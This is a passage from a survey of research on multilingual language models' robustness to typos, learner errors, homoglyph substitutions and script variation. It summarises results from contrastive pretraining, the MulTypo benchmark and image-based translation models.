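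As a defence, they continued pretraining XLM-R, a multilingual model, on pairs of sentences from before and after an edit, including language learners' sentences paired with native speakers' corrections. As in RoCBert, the model learned to predict hidden words and to match the two versions of a sentence through contrastive learning. They then fine-tuned the models on English examples only and tested them in other languages.

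The table shows scores on sentences with errors. The last column adds English training examples with generated noise.

| Task | XLM-R | Pretraining on errors | With contrastive learning | With noisy English examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of a flight question, accuracy | 89.65 | 93.10 | 93.80 | 94.57 |
| Details in a flight question, F1 | 62.30 | 67.47 | 67.45 | 80.68 |
| Names, F1 | 69.48 | 72.32 | 72.37 | – |
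| Sentence inference, accuracy | 74.38 | 74.83 | 75.06 | – |

Contrastive learning gave almost no improvement over pretraining alone on the same noisy sentences. It had a much larger effect in RoCBert's small-scale tests, but those used targeted attacks. Typical Wikipedia errors may be mild enough that a model can learn to handle them just by predicting hidden words.

Much of the gain has little to do with robustness, since the full method also raised the F1 score for details, such as the departure city, from 71.45 to 84.07 on clean flight questions. The gap between clean and noisy text also narrowed, from 9.2 points to 3.4. The improvement was largest in Hindi, the only language in these tests with a non-Latin script. The number of irrelevant words that the model marked as details fell from 671 to 204 on noisy Hindi questions and from 460 to 180 on clean ones. The errors in the test questions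 come from the same Wikipedia histories as much of the training text, which probably favours the method.

The team also made Japanese and Chinese test sets but left them out because the experts found only 92.3% of the Japanese sentences and 86.2% of the Chinese sentences realistic, below the required 95%. Japanese is difficult to alter convincingly because it mixes three scripts. "Tobacco" can be written 煙草, たばこ or タバコ, so a change of script may be stylistic, whereas choosing the wrong Chinese character in the typing software is an error.

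*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* tests 18 open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Its program, MulTypo, picks longer words more often and then replaces, adds, drops or swaps letters. It replaces a letter only with one from a neighbouring key, and swaps two letters only if they are typed with different hands. It leaves numbers unchanged so that a typing error can't alter a mathematics problem.

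The table shows average scores before and after errors in 10% of the words, with the relative loss in brackets.

| Language | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 56.4 → 57.5 (gain of 2.0%) | 62.3 → 58.8 (5.6%) |
| Arabic | 51.3 → 46.3 (9.7%) | 47.2 → 44.6 (5.5%) |
| Hindi | 45.6 → 41.3 (9.4%) | 41.0 → 36.9 (10.0%) |
| Bengali | 47.3 → 42.3 (10.6%) | 38.3 → 31.6 (17.5%) |
| Russian | 57.3 → 50.5 (11.9%) | 55.0 → 52.4 (4.7%) |

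Performance fell more in Hindi and Bengali than in English for both model families, while Arabic did about as well as English with Qwen3. The languages don't all have the same test sets, so the comparison is rough. The Arabic result is also less certain because native speakers found MulTypo's Arabic errors no more natural than random ones. They preferred MulTypo's errors in Hindi, Bengali and Tamil.

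Larger Gemma models lost less accuracy (9.9% for the smallest, 3.7% for the largest), but Qwen3 models showed no such trend. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raised scores without making models more robust. The study tests only typing errors and does not train models to withstand them. Like the Wikipedia tests, it leaves out Thai, which also places vowel signs around its consonants.

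### Translating from a picture of the text

In *Robust Open-Vocabulary Translation from Visual Text Representations*, Salesky, Etter and Post (2021) trained translation models that take source sentences as images instead of tokens.

Their program draws each sentence as one long greyscale image and cuts it into overlapping slices, much as speech recognition divides a recording into short windows. A small convolutional network turns each slice into a list of numbers, which replaces the usual embedding. The rest of the model is a standard Transformer, and it still writes the English translation in subword units. Slices can cut through a letter, so the model has to learn where letters begin and end.

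The team trained a separate model for each of seven languages on about 200,000 sentences from TED talks. The table shows BLEU scores on unaltered text.

| Translation into English from | Subword model | Image model |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 32.1 | 31.6 |
| Chinese | 18.3 | 17.6 |
| Japanese | 14.4 | 13.1 |
| Korean | 17.0 | 16.6 |
| Russian | 25.4 | 25.0 |
| French | 36.7 | 36.2 |
| German | 33.6 | 35.1 |

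The image model did slightly worse than the subword model in six languages and better in German. With 8.7 million Chinese sentence pairs, it overtook the subword model, scoring 21.3 to 20.2. Image slices produce longer sequences than subwords, so training took up to twice as long at the settings that usually worked best.

The differences were much larger on altered text. The team replaced Russian letters with Latin ones that look the same, such as Cyrillic *а* with Latin *a*. Even when they replaced every letter that has a Latin lookalike, the image model's score barely changed, while the subword model's score fell towards zero. A model that read single characters did no better than the subword model, scoring 0.2 BLEU with half the words altered.

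Arabic vowel marks, the attack that nearly defeated AraBERT, lowered the image model's score by at most 4 points and the subword model's by up to 31. The marks change only 1% to 5% of the pixels. In one example, a speaker says that she is Canadian and the youngest of seven children. With vowel marks added, the subword model produced "We grew up as a teacher, and we gave me a hug." The image model's translation still said that she was Canadian and the youngest, but it called the other children sisters.

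Images also helped when letters changed places, although that alters the image more. With heavy scrambling of German words, the image model scored 25.9 and the subword model 1.9. Salesky and colleagues also scrambled the syllable blocks in Korean words. They left Chinese and Japanese out of these tests because most words in those languages have only one or two characters. They also didn't test look-alike Chinese characters, so their results don't show whether an image model would connect 此 with 比. The later moderation tests on Chinese suggest that images help with look-alikes from other scripts but not with split characters.

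The advantage nearly disappeared on errors that people made. The table shows BLEU scores on Reddit comments and, for Russian, patent summaries with many recognition errors.

| Language | Subwords | Single characters | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 26.4 | 26.7 | 26.3 |
| German | 18.2 | 20.7 | 20.4 |
| Japanese | 4.3 | 3.7 | 5.2 |
| Russian | 9.9 | 10.3 | 10.5 |

These texts differ from TED talks in subject and style as well as spelling, which lowered every model's score and may have hidden some of the benefit. The image model had its clearest lead in Japanese, but a score of 5.2 is too low for usable translations.
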